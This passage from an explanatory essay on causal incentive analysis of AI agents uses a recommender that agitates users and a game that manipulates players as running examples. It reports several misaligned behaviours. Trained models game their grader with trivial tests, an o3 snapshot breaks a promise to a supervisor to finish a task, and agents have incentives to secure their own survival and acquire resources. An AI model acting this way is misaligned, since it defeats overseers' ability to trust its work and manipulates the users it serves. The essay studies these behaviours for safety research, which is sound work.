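To prove that a directed path from D to U through X is necessary, suppose the graph has none. Then either no directed path runs from D to X or none runs from X to U, since joining two such paths would give a path from D to U through X.

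- If no path runs from D to X, the lemma from the posts discussion gives X_d = X. So U_{X_d} is the utility when someone sets X to the value it has already, which is simply U.
- If no path runs from X to U, then setting X to any value at all leaves U unchanged, and again U_{X_d} = U.

Both equalities hold for every setting of the noise, so the averages are equal in every context and under every policy, and there can be no incentive.

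Conversely, suppose the graph has a path D → Z₁ → … → U that includes X. The proof uses a model in which there is an incentive on X. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each variable on the path copy the one before it, and set every other variable to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which yields a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have under d = 0, X would be 0, the variables after it would copy that 0, and the utility U_{X_0} would be 0. This differs from 1, so there is an incentive on X. In the posts graph, this would be a world where outrage always agitates users, agitated users always click, moderate users never do, and the post has no direct effect on clicks.

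The copying model is artificial, but it shows that no better graphical test is possible. When the path exists, the graph alone cannot rule out an incentive, so one has to examine the functions.

A missing path rules out any incentive to influence a variable, but a path that is present shows only that there may be one. Ruling out an incentive doesn't require the untestable assumption about noise behind the 0.285 figure, because the equality holds for each user. In the posts example, if users clicked on outrage at a rate of 0.46 whether they were moderate or agitated, and the calm row stayed the same, every arrow in the graph would remain, since opinion would still affect clicks on calm posts. Outrage would still be the best choice. But giving users the opinions they would have had after a calm post would leave clicks at 0.46, so the agent would have no incentive to influence opinion.

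An agent may not act on an incentive it has. Suppose the click rates are the original ones, but outrage raises the chance of agitation from 0.1 only to 0.15. Outrage then yields 0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.3025 clicks, less than the 0.32 from calm, so the recommender shows calm posts. If those calm posts came with the opinions that outrage would have produced, clicks would be 0.33. This differs from 0.32, so there is still an incentive on opinion under the definition. The recommender would benefit from more agitation, but it can produce it only by showing outrage, which loses more clicks from moderate users than it gains from agitated ones. It switches to outrage once outrage agitates more than 20% of users.

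The graph is the same on both sides of that threshold. This is what the limitation on comparing incentives, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, amounts to in practice: a diagram can show a designer where to look, but whether the recommender will agitate people depends on magnitudes that have to come from data. (Whether it agitates them intentionally is a further question, and needs a different comparison.)

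### Resources and survival

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to share subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring more computing power. Carey suggests viewing these subgoals as undesired instrumental control incentives.

Suppose an agent has eight hours to process as many files as it can, and one machine processes 10 files an hour. If the agent starts at once, it finishes 80. If it spends the first hour acquiring a second machine, it processes 20 an hour for the remaining seven hours and finishes 140, so acquiring the machine is the better policy. If it spent that hour but still ended up with one machine, it would finish only 70. The difference of 70 files between the last two cases is the agent's incentive to influence its computing power. The agent's objective is only to process files, but it has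 this incentive because its decision affects the number of machines, which affects how many files it processes.

Survival has the same structure. If the agent stops running at noon, it processes nothing in the afternoon, so there is a path from "still running at noon" to the total. Such a path exists for almost any objective that depends on the agent's later work, so survival has value of control for agents with these objectives, however modest the task.

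An incentive also requires a path from the decision to survival. A file-processing program that can't affect its off switch has no such path, just as the chess program has no way to make its opponent resign. If the file-processing program gains access to the scheduler that controls when it stops, it gains the path, even though its objective is the same and it already had value of control over its survival. Value of control is therefore useful to a designer who wants advance warning, because it identifies the variables that an agent could gain an incentive to influence when it gets new tools.

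As before, the path shows only that the incentive is possible. Getting machines may take more time than it saves. If the agent has less than two hours for the files, it would do better to start work on them at once.

### Several decisions

When an agent makes several decisions, whether there is an incentive at one of them can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9-9. The agent sets one digit and then the other, and gets a utility of 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. If the first digit is 9, the second dial's setting determines whether the lock opens, so there is an incentive on that setting. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the agent does next, so there is no such incentive.

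Carey's solution is to hold the other decisions to a given policy, which leaves a model with a single decision, and to apply the ordinary definition to it. One then has to specify which policies to try:

| Name | The incentive is present for |
|---|---|
| A-pre-optimal | every policy |
| A-optimal | every optimal policy |
| E-optimal | at least one optimal policy |
| E-pre-optimal | at least one policy |

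Each kind of incentive implies those below it. The incentive on the lock's second dial is A-optimal because the only optimal policy starts with 9. It is not A-pre-optimal, because a policy could start with 8. Suppose a manufacturing fault makes the lock also open whenever the first digit is 0. Entering 0 and then anything is now optimal too, and an agent that does this has no use for the second dial. The incentive remains E-optimal but is no longer A-optimal.

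The graphical criterion can still rule out incentives. Carey proves that if we redraw every decision except one as a chance node and find no path from the remaining decision through X to the utility, there is no incentive of any of the four kinds at that decision.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that holding the other decisions fixed is not always realistic, because policies adapt. For example, an adversary who learns that an agent has gained information may become more cautious, which can leave the agent worse off than it would have been without the information. One alternative is to treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision, but this works only with one agent and no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to.

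*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) draws on an older tool, strategic reliance, for finding which decisions have to be analysed together. One decision *strategically relies* on another if changing the rule for the other can make an optimal rule for the first suboptimal. On the original lock, the second digit relies on the first. If the agent starts with 8, no second digit can open the lock, so "always choose 3" is an optimal rule for the second digit, but it stops being optimal if the agent starts with 9. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced the notion and showed how to read such dependencies from the graph.

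### An application to multi-step plans

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used the criterion to design a training method to address *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused especially on multi-step hacks, because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a sequence of actions. Each action affects later states, and those states affect later rewards, so the graph has a path from the action through every later state to later rewards. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on, so later rewards are not part of the utility for that action. The MONA paper proves that an ordinary agent has an incentive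 to influence the states and rewards at the current step and all later ones, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the state, reward and approval at the current step.

To see whether this changed behaviour, the researchers had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote test cases and earned a reward if they were valid and correct. Then it wrote code and earned a reward according to those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same expected output. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. Under MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did much better on those separate tests. This held across ten random seeds. It is good evidence that removing a path from the objective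 can remove the behaviour that depended on it, at least over two steps and in a model that had learned the behaviour from the reward.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its approval score, so it could gain by persuading a human rater that a bad action will turn out well. They also note that the theorem covers only what training rewards, so a model that has acquired goals in some other way might still pursue a multi-step hack. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems because its agents cannot learn strategies that work very well for reasons the overseer doesn't understand.

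### Two diagrams of one system

MONA also requires that the approval score not depend on how the agent's actions turned out. When the researchers let it depend on outcomes, multi-step hacking could return, even though each action was still trained only on its immediate score.

Carey credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with a puzzle in which the incentive depends on how we draw the system. A recommender often has two parts, a predictor that estimates how many clicks each post will get and a selector that shows the post with the highest estimate. If we draw the whole system as one agent that maximises clicks, there is a path from post to opinion to clicks, so the criterion finds an incentive to influence opinion. If we draw only the selector as the agent, its utility is the predictor's estimate. The post still changes opinion, but opinion does not affect an estimate the predictor has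 already made, so the criterion finds no such incentive.

Both diagrams describe the same software, which agitates the same users. The predictor learned from real clicks, so its estimate of 0.46 for outrage already includes clicks caused by agitation. Carey's own version uses a *Q-learner*, a program that picks the action with the highest estimated future reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues find the same thing in *actor-critic* systems, where one component acts and another scores its actions.

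Everitt, Fox and colleagues report that the single-decision criterion is safe to use only if no other mechanism adapts to the change under consideration. The selector does not meet this condition. If something stopped posts from affecting opinion and the engineers retrained the predictor, the estimate for outrage would fall to 0.285, and the selector would switch to calm posts at 0.32. The selector's choice therefore depends on the posts' influence on opinion, even though its own diagram shows no incentive to influence opinion. A missing path is reassuring only if the diagram also includes whatever trained the system's parts. Carey regards the wider problem of which variables to treat as decisions as unsolved.

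### Knowing the graph

Applying the criterion also requires knowing the graph. Carey and colleagues cite an argument by John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions.

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that adds utility nodes to a causal graph. For each variable that contributes value of its own, the algorithm creates a utility node and draws arrows to it from that variable and from the variable's direct effects. A variable that contributes no value of its own gets no utility node, though it may still matter as a means. The algorithm saves the modeller work and may prevent mistakes, but someone still has to supply the causal graph.

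Relationships that change over time are particularly hard to handle. Suppose that outrage agitates new users, but that after a few months of exposure they recognise it as bait and stop reacting. The arrow from post to opinion then exists in January but is gone by June, unless the recommender showed mostly calm posts in the meantime. A fixed diagram can represent this only with separate nodes for each month and every arrow that might exist under some history. Each extra arrow makes it harder to rule out an incentive to influence a variable, until the criterion allows a possible incentive for almost every variable.

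Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive to influence one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, clicks might depend on a user's mood and not on their politics, but the posts that worsen the user's mood might also harden their political views. A recommender that optimises for clicks would then have an incentive to influence mood and none to influence politics, but it would still choose much the same posts as one rewarded for hardening political views.

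## Influence that serves no goal

A recommender can also change opinions when it gains nothing by doing so. In the altered posts example, users click on outrage at a rate of 0.46 and on calm posts at 0.32, whatever their opinion. That recommender has no instrumental control incentive on opinion, but it agitates as many users as the original one does. Carey gives the example of persuasive videos that users would have clicked on even if their preferences had not changed.

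The two recommenders behave differently when they get new options. Suppose the platform adds a third kind of post, fury, which agitates 90% of users. In the original version, moderate users click on fury at a rate of 0.25 and agitated users at 0.60, the same rates as for outrage. Expected clicks are then 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.565, so the recommender switches from outrage to fury because fury agitates more people. In the altered version, fury gets 0.46 clicks from everyone, as outrage does, so the recommender is indifferent between the two. Influence that arises as a by-product can be as large as influence that serves the objective, but the objective gives the agent no reason to increase it.

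### The impact incentive

Carey's *impact incentive* covers both cases. The modeller chooses a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ between two values of X, and a threshold c. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(X^π, X^π′)] > c.

Here X^π is the value X takes when the agent follows π, and X^π′ is the value it would take under the baseline with the same noise.

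For the posts, let the baseline be showing calm posts, and let δ be 1 if the user's two opinions differ and 0 if they match. The average distance is then the share of users whom the choice of post affects. That share is 50% in the original model, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.5. If users' reactions to the two posts are independent, as in the variant that we cannot distinguish from the original by experiment, the share is 58%. Carey notes that comparing the two distributions of opinion instead avoids this problem, since a randomised trial can measure both. However, changes that offset each other do not show up in this comparison. For example, a post that agitates 10% of users and calms another 10% affects 20% of users but leaves the overall rate of agitation unchanged.

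The result also depends on the baseline. If the platform has always shown outrage and the modeller uses that as the baseline, the recommender has no impact on opinion. And because the definition requires *every* optimal policy to move X, a tie between policies can remove the incentive. If calm posts also earned 0.46 clicks in the altered version, showing them would be optimal too, and the recommender could leave opinions alone without losing clicks.

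Carey proves that a graph admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and some utility node are both descendants of the decision. The printed definition limits X to variables that are *not* descendants of the decision, but this must be a mistake, because it would make the theorem false. If X is not a descendant, it has the same value under every policy, so the distance is zero. If no utility node is a descendant, the decision doesn't affect the agent's utility, so every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact. For the converse, let the decision be 0 or 1, and let the variables on the paths to X and to the utility copy it. The only optimal policy is to choose 1, which makes X equal to 1, whereas a baseline of always choosing 0 makes X equal to 0.

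An instrumental control incentive requires a chain from the decision through X to the utility. For an impact incentive a fork is enough, with one branch leading to X and another to the utility. Any graph that admits the first incentive therefore admits the second, but in a particular model either can occur alone:

| Version of the posts example | Agitation under the best policy (0.1 after calm) | Instrumental control incentive on opinion | Impact incentive, relative to calm |
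|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks depend only on the post | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| Outrage agitates only 15% of users | 0.1 | Yes | No |

The third row is the recommender from the previous section that would gain from more agitation but loses too many clicks by showing outrage.

The new criterion rules out few side effects. It requires that the agent can affect both its own utility and X, and the first requirement is nearly always met, since any agent worth building can affect its own utility. A graph can therefore rule out a side effect on X only when it shows that the agent cannot affect X.

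*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes how an objective that sounds protective can influence a user as a by-product. A system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. The theories turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state if the system does nothing. Suppose the system scores every action by the preferences Bob had at the start. If he was already a conspiracy theorist then, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. This keeps him from recovering, even though his later opinions do not enter the score and there is therefore no instrumental control incentive on them. Carroll and colleagues call this outcome "reward lock-in".

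### Matching players in a mobile game

Carey and colleagues proposed a related objective, which rewards the recommender for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's *original* opinions rather than for actual clicks. This removes the path from influenced opinion to reward, and with it the instrumental control incentive. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argue that the agent may still behave as if the incentive were there.

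Armstrong and Gorman give the example of an algorithm that chooses a new player's first opponent in a mobile game, with the objective of getting the player to spend money. If the opponent is highly skilled and carries an expensive item, the new player loses, concludes that the item is the key to winning, and buys it. They cite a patent for this kind of matching.

The match affects spending through two mediators. One is R, the player's ranking of the items on sale, which starts at R₀. The other is K, what the player learns about how to play. To remove the algorithm's incentive to influence R, the designers have it predict what the player would spend if R were still R₀ and K were whatever the match had made it.

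In the first version of the game, the shop sells a wooden spoon, a longsword, and a flashy sword that costs more than the longsword but is no better. A new player learns that swords are useful from an opponent carrying either sword, so K is the same. Only R differs, because an opponent with the flashy sword makes the player overrate it. To evaluate that opponent, the algorithm has to predict what a player who knows swords are useful but still has the original ranking would buy. It has plenty of data on such players, because they include everyone who faced the longsword, and they buy the longsword because it is cheaper. The algorithm therefore predicts the same spending for both opponents, so it has no incentive to choose the manipulative match or to avoid it. Armstrong and Gorman point out that removing an incentive towards a bad policy often leaves the policy permissible.

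In the second version, a flashy mace replaces the flashy sword. Maces and swords require different skills, and players pick up the skills they see in use. K now differs between the two matches, and it always changes together with R. With invented prices of $5 for the longsword and $20 for the mace, the data look like this:

| Opponent's weapon | Knowledge K | Ranking R | Player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
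| Longsword | Sword skills | Original | $5 |
| Mace | Mace skills | Mace overrated | $20 |
| Mace, with the ranking reset | Mace skills | Original | Never observed |

The algorithm needs the figure in the last row, and two explanations fit all its data. If players buy what they rank highly, the missing figure is $5 and the remedy works. If they buy what they know how to use, the figure is $20, and the algorithm will push the mace on new players as it did before. In the second case, K acts as a proxy for R.

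The algorithm can go wrong even if it doesn't settle on the wrong explanation. A model that divides the credit equally between K and R predicts $12.50 for the mace opponent, which is still more than $5. With these two options, the algorithm chooses the manipulative match if it gives K any credit.

More data would eventually include some players who learned mace skills and kept their original ranking, but such players may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The algorithm would then choose everyone's opponents based on what this artist bought. Armstrong and Gorman expect that when K and R share information, the remedy will generally leave the manipulation in place, make the algorithm unpredictable, or both.

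This argument does not refute the theorem about instrumental control incentives, because the theorem applies to an objective that uses the correct counterfactual. The algorithm in the game has to estimate that counterfactual from data that cannot determine it. This is the same difficulty with cross-world quantities as before, and here it changes what the agent does.

### The replies

In the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's post, Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the criticised paper, agreed that an agent can still influence a variable that lacks a control incentive. He thought this especially likely when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. He wrote that the incentive does capture the agent's instrumental goals, and that his group had just renamed it the *instrumental* control incentive to distinguish it from control as a side effect.

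Armstrong answered that the problem was "more dangerous than that", because an agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Everitt acknowledged that there might be subtleties here. Comparing the fury post with the matching algorithm shows why Armstrong's distinction matters. A recommender whose clicks depend only on the post gains nothing by choosing the more agitating of two equally popular posts. But as long as K rises and falls with R, the matching algorithm will choose whichever opponent distorts the player's ranking most. Calling that distortion a "side effect" is misleading, because the term suggests something haphazard.

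The researcher Koen Holtman defended the remedy as a partial one. In his example, a system picks a sequence of five posts for a user. At each step, the user either clicks the link to the next post or leaves the site. Users click a link to a post about cats half the time, and a first link to a post about pandas 40% of the time. But after reading one panda post, they click every further panda link. Five panda posts therefore earn 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, while five cat posts earn only 0.97. If the system ignores the change in users' interests, it expects only 0.66 clicks from the panda posts and chooses cats. The remedy makes the system overlook the gains from changing people's minds, as its designers intended.

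Holtman also noted that the remedy leaves the arrow from posts to opinion in place, so if every available post changes opinions, then opinions will change whatever the system chooses. He doubted, too, that a real platform could build an accurate model of one user's original opinions from that user's clicks. It would have to pool data from many users, most of whom have already seen many recommended posts, which would make original opinions hard to distinguish from influenced ones. Carey and colleagues had suggested training the click model on data in which each user sees only one post. Holtman thought this would work, but would discard so much data that recommendations might become much worse.

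For the game, he suggested resetting K to its original value as well as R, and doing the same for any other mediators the modeller can identify. Each addition makes the remedy safer against proxies but also weakens the algorithm's ability to raise spending by any route, legitimate or not. He noted that resetting every mediator would amount to choosing opponents with a random number generator.

### The Q-learner

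Both sides of that exchange assume that everyone agrees on what the agent is. Christiano's puzzle, which the previous section described with a predictor and a selector, removes that assumption. In Carey's version, a Q-learner in state S makes a decision D, which leads to a new state S′ and a reward R. It chooses by comparing learned estimates Q(s, d) of the reward that follows decision d in state s. We can draw the agent as the whole program or as only the part that compares the estimates.

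| | Whole program | Comparing part only |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Reward R | Estimate Q(s, d) |
| Path from D through S′ to the utility | Yes | No |
| Instrumental control incentive on S′ | Possible | Ruled out |
| Impact incentive on S′ | Possible | Possible |

In the second drawing, the effect on S′ counts as a side effect, but the software is the same, and Carey warns that harmful influence on S′ "may still be finely-tuned to the agent's objective". Carey notes that trying to repair the drawing by adding the Q-function as another decision-maker, whose goal is to make its estimates accurate, does not change which variables meet the criterion for an instrumental control incentive.

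In the posts example, S′ is the user's opinion after the post and R is the click. Suppose the original recommender is a Q-learner and the platform adds a new post, fury. Once the recommender has tried fury often enough, its estimate for that post reaches 0.565 and it switches from outrage to fury. It has moved towards greater agitation because agitation produces clicks, even though the second drawing has no path from agitation to its utility.

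Whether agitation is a means or a side effect here depends on whether we count the learning as part of the agent. If posts stopped affecting opinion, a retrained program would switch to calm posts, as in the previous section, but a program with frozen estimates would keep showing outrage. A designer who tests only the frozen program will therefore classify agitation as a side effect, even though training selected it because it served the training objective.

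The same test applies to the matching algorithm. Suppose that opponents with maces still teach mace skills but no longer impress players. If rankings drove purchases, players now learn to use a mace but buy the longsword. After retraining on these purchases, the algorithm stops favouring the mace opponent, so its earlier behaviour depended on distorting the rankings, even though its designers had removed that incentive from the diagram. If skills drove purchases, players still buy the mace, the algorithm still chooses the same opponent, and the distorted rankings were a side effect.

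## Intention and knowledge of the causal path

A recommender that learned from clicks may show outrage because outrage agitates people, even if its program never refers to agitation. Whether it *intends* to agitate them depends on the reason for its choice, and people weigh intention when they assign blame. An instrumental control incentive does not establish whether the recommender has this intention, since it concerns only whether optimal policies gain or lose through their effect on a variable.

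### When the effect would happen anyway

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. They imagine the agent taking an alternative action while certain variables keep the values that the original action would have given them. If the alternative is now at least as good, the effect on those variables was reason enough for the original action.

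In the trolley problem, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one man. A bystander who pulls it intends to save the five, because leaving the lever alone would be at least as good if they would survive anyway. If the one man would die anyway, pulling the lever would still be better because it saves the five, so his death is a side effect.

An agent may have several reasons for an action, each sufficient on its own. Suppose a man plants a bomb to kill two people and would plant it for either death alone. He would still plant it if one of them were going to die anyway, so testing each death separately would wrongly imply that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test sets of variables, and count a variable as intended if it belongs to a *minimal* set that passes, meaning one with no smaller subset that also passes.

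Whether the agent intends an outcome also depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a philanthropist values schools and clinics equally and picks a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. If five schools would be supported either way, he would switch to the other programme, so the test implies that he intends to support only schools. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the test implies that he intends to support both. The modeller has to choose the set of alternatives, called the *reference set*, and they suggest using the default action or the one society regards as moral.

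*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines what it means to intend a particular outcome in particular circumstances. One example is a recommender whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, giving the recommender extra watch time. The 2018 definition treats the best possible outcome as the intended one, so it can imply that the recommender intends this extra watch time, which it cannot influence. Under the 2024 definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if it believes the outcome depended on its decision. In the posts example, a user with E_O = 0.05 becomes agitated after either post, so a recommender that knew this could not intentionally agitate that user.

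### When the action would lose its effect

"Had the action made no difference" can mean that the effect would happen anyway or that it would not happen at all. Carey gives a definition for each. Let π* be the policy the agent chose and π′ a worse one. There is *additive intent* on the variables in a minimal set Z if

E_π′[U_{Z_π*}] ≥ E_π*[U],

so that the worse policy catches up once it gains the chosen policy's effect on Z. There is *subtractive intent* if

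E_π*[U_{Z_π′}] ≤ E_π′[U],

so that the chosen policy loses its advantage once it has only the worse policy's effect on Z. Carey shows that the two earlier definitions are equivalent to additive intent.

In the posts example, π* shows outrage posts and earns 0.46 clicks, while π′ shows calm posts and earns 0.32. If the agent showed calm posts but opinions ended up as they would after outrage posts, it would earn 0.42. This is less than 0.46, so the agent has no additive intent on opinion. If it showed outrage posts but opinions ended up as they would after calm posts, it would earn 0.285. This is less than 0.32, so the agent has subtractive intent on opinion.

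The two tests give different results because the post and opinions interact. Without that interaction, the tests would always give the same result. When opinions are held where outrage would leave them, outrage earns 0.04 more than calm. When opinions are held where calm would leave them, outrage earns 0.035 less than calm. The difference between these two figures, 0.075, is the interaction term from the earlier decomposition.

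| Version of the posts example | Best post | Incentive on opinion | Additive intent | Subtractive intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage agitates 60% (original) | Outrage | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outrage agitates 25% | Outrage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outrage agitates 15% | Calm | Yes | No | No |
| Clicks depend only on the post | Outrage | No | No | No |

The subtractive test fits ordinary judgement better here. The recommender shows outrage only because outrage agitates people, and most of us would say that a person who did the same, understanding the effect, agitated people intentionally. The additive test also gives odd results as outrage agitates more users. When it agitates 25% of them, outrage earns 0.3375 and calm posts with the same opinions would earn 0.35, so there is additive intent. Once outrage agitates more than a third of users, the additive intent disappears, although the recommender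 gains more from agitation.

Whether the recommender counts as having additive intent on opinion even depends on how detailed the diagram is. Suppose we add the headline as a variable between post and click, so that clicks depend on headline and opinion. Calm posts would then do as well as outrage posts if both the headline and the opinion were as outrage would make them, but not if only one of them were. Headline and opinion therefore form a minimal set, so the recommender now counts as having additive intent on opinion, though nothing about it has changed.

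Subtractive intent has a different fault, which is that it counts as intended the effects a plan relies on as well as those that motivated it. Suppose you choose restaurant A over B because the food is slightly better, and your friend will go wherever you go. If you went to A while your friend went to B, the evening would be a failure. You therefore have subtractive intent to bring your friend to A, although your friend gave you no reason to prefer A to B.

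Neither test covers what lawyers call indirect intent, which includes side effects the agent knew were almost certain. For example, someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. Both tests share the graphical criterion for an instrumental control incentive, so a missing path rules out intent as well as the incentive.

### Testing intention from behaviour

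These definitions apply to a model of the agent's *beliefs*. Ward and colleagues discuss a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him, who loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. The man did not intend this death, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else.

An AI system's beliefs are hard to determine, so Ward and colleagues also proposed a behavioural test, in which the experimenter fixes an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. They proved that this test matches the belief-based definition if the system responds optimally to every intervention and changes policy only for a strict gain. They applied the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the end of each level. An agent trained only with the coin at the end kept running there even when the coin was placed right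 in front of it, so getting the coin was not its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end once it could take the coin.

Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that an outcome was already settled. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about aspirin, the model urged the user to call for help. When told that an ambulance was already coming, it answered the question about aspirin instead, which Ward and colleagues took as evidence that it had intended to get the user medical help. A weakness of this method is that the added sentence can also affect the model in other ways. In another case, GPT-4 translated a French text about making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4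 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about, or shifted the model's balance between helping and avoiding harm.

### Do trained models aim at the grader's verdict?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models trained by reinforcement learning aim for high scores from their *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs. High scores alone can't show this, because good work and work that the grader scores highly usually look the same. Asking in the prompt is also unreliable. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test, and wrote the code that users preferred. The researchers therefore changed models' beliefs by further training instead.

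The researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain habit, such as using double quotation marks in code, while users or the company's leadership prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models behave, so the models have no behaviour to imitate. The researchers measured the difference in how often the two copies showed the habit. The parties' preferences had to conflict because, in early trials that gave only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it.

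As a check, the team trained three models to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

They then examined snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's pull on coding style grew between the earliest and the latest snapshot, while the balance between the other parties changed little. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task:

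| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests were also more sensitive to the grader's preferences than the original models. For one coding habit, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

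This is good evidence that the late snapshot chose some of its actions for their effect on the verdict. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would not have dropped from 87% to 9% when only the beliefs about who rewards what changed. The experiment only approximates Ward and colleagues' test, because it changes which actions win approval, whereas their test would guarantee approval whatever the model did. It also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that the documents may have altered more than the intended beliefs.

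### What a robust agent must know

The late snapshot acted on beliefs about a causal path. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to cope with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices.

Suppose a person gets a utility of 0.6 with an umbrella in any weather. Without one, they get 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. An experimenter forces rain with probability p, otherwise leaves the weather alone, and tells the person p. If the person starts carrying the umbrella once p passes 0.25, both options must have the same expected utility at that point, so the chance of dry weather there is 0.6. This is 0.75 times the natural chance of dry weather, so the natural chance of rain is 20%. The experimenter could test whether air pressure affects rain by forcing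 a change in pressure and checking whether the switching point moves. With enough such queries, the experimenter can recover the graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, except in exceptional cases where effects cancel exactly. If the agent's choices are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may miss weak links.

The assumptions are strong. The agent must choose well, without retraining, under every mixture of *local* interventions, which change a variable without reference to the others. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. The 2024 proof also requires that the decision not affect utility through the environment. This excludes the posts example, where the post affects utility partly through opinion. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025)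 extends the result to such cases.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace robustness to shifts with competence at many goals. Their agent observes the whole state of a finite environment whose rules do not change and in which every state is reachable from every other. It can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. By offering it either-or goals and seeing which option it pursues, one can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

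√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.75 with two subgoals, which is almost useless, and 0.075 with 101. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even an optimal policy gives no information about the probabilities except that they lie between 0 and 1.

Both theorems show that the agent's policy contains the information in a model, but not that any part of the agent resembles a causal diagram or that the agent consults one when it acts.

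### Exploiting a path that nothing represents

An agent can exploit a causal path with far less knowledge. Suppose a recommender shows each of two posts to 1,000 users, counts the clicks, and from then on shows the post that got more. If one of the posts provokes outrage, the recommender will almost certainly choose it and so benefit from users' agitation, even though it stores only the two click counts and no information about users' opinions.

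Like the retrained Q-learner, this program would switch to calm if posts stopped agitating people and it counted again. From outside, it would therefore look like an agent with subtractive intent on opinion. Under the belief-based definitions it has no such intent, because it has no beliefs about opinion. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't apply either, because the program adapts only by collecting new data. Richens and colleagues trace a broader version of this idea to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it.

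Selection can also find paths that the designer overlooked, as it has in evolved circuits. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) simulated a bacterium-like body steered by a small controller. Controllers near food lasted longer, and when one expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over the body. Shkolnikov expected the controllers to learn to steer by their sensors. Selection instead favoured a nearly constant backward push, which kept the body too slow for its heading to update. The push and a weak built-in guidance signal together held the body just inside the feeding area. A constant push with no input from sensors, position or a clock produced the same gain, so the controller needed no information about the path it used. When Shkolnikov made the guidance signal out of date, the push no longer reliably kept the body near food, and selection produced controllers that used the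 food sensor.

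## Learning systems that change their own data

A program that only outputs predictions can still influence the outcomes it predicts, because people act on predictions. A prediction is therefore a decision variable, and the outcome can be one of its descendants. If a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions that affect their own target *performative*. Their other examples include traffic forecasts, which change the routes drivers take, and crime forecasts, which change where the police patrol.

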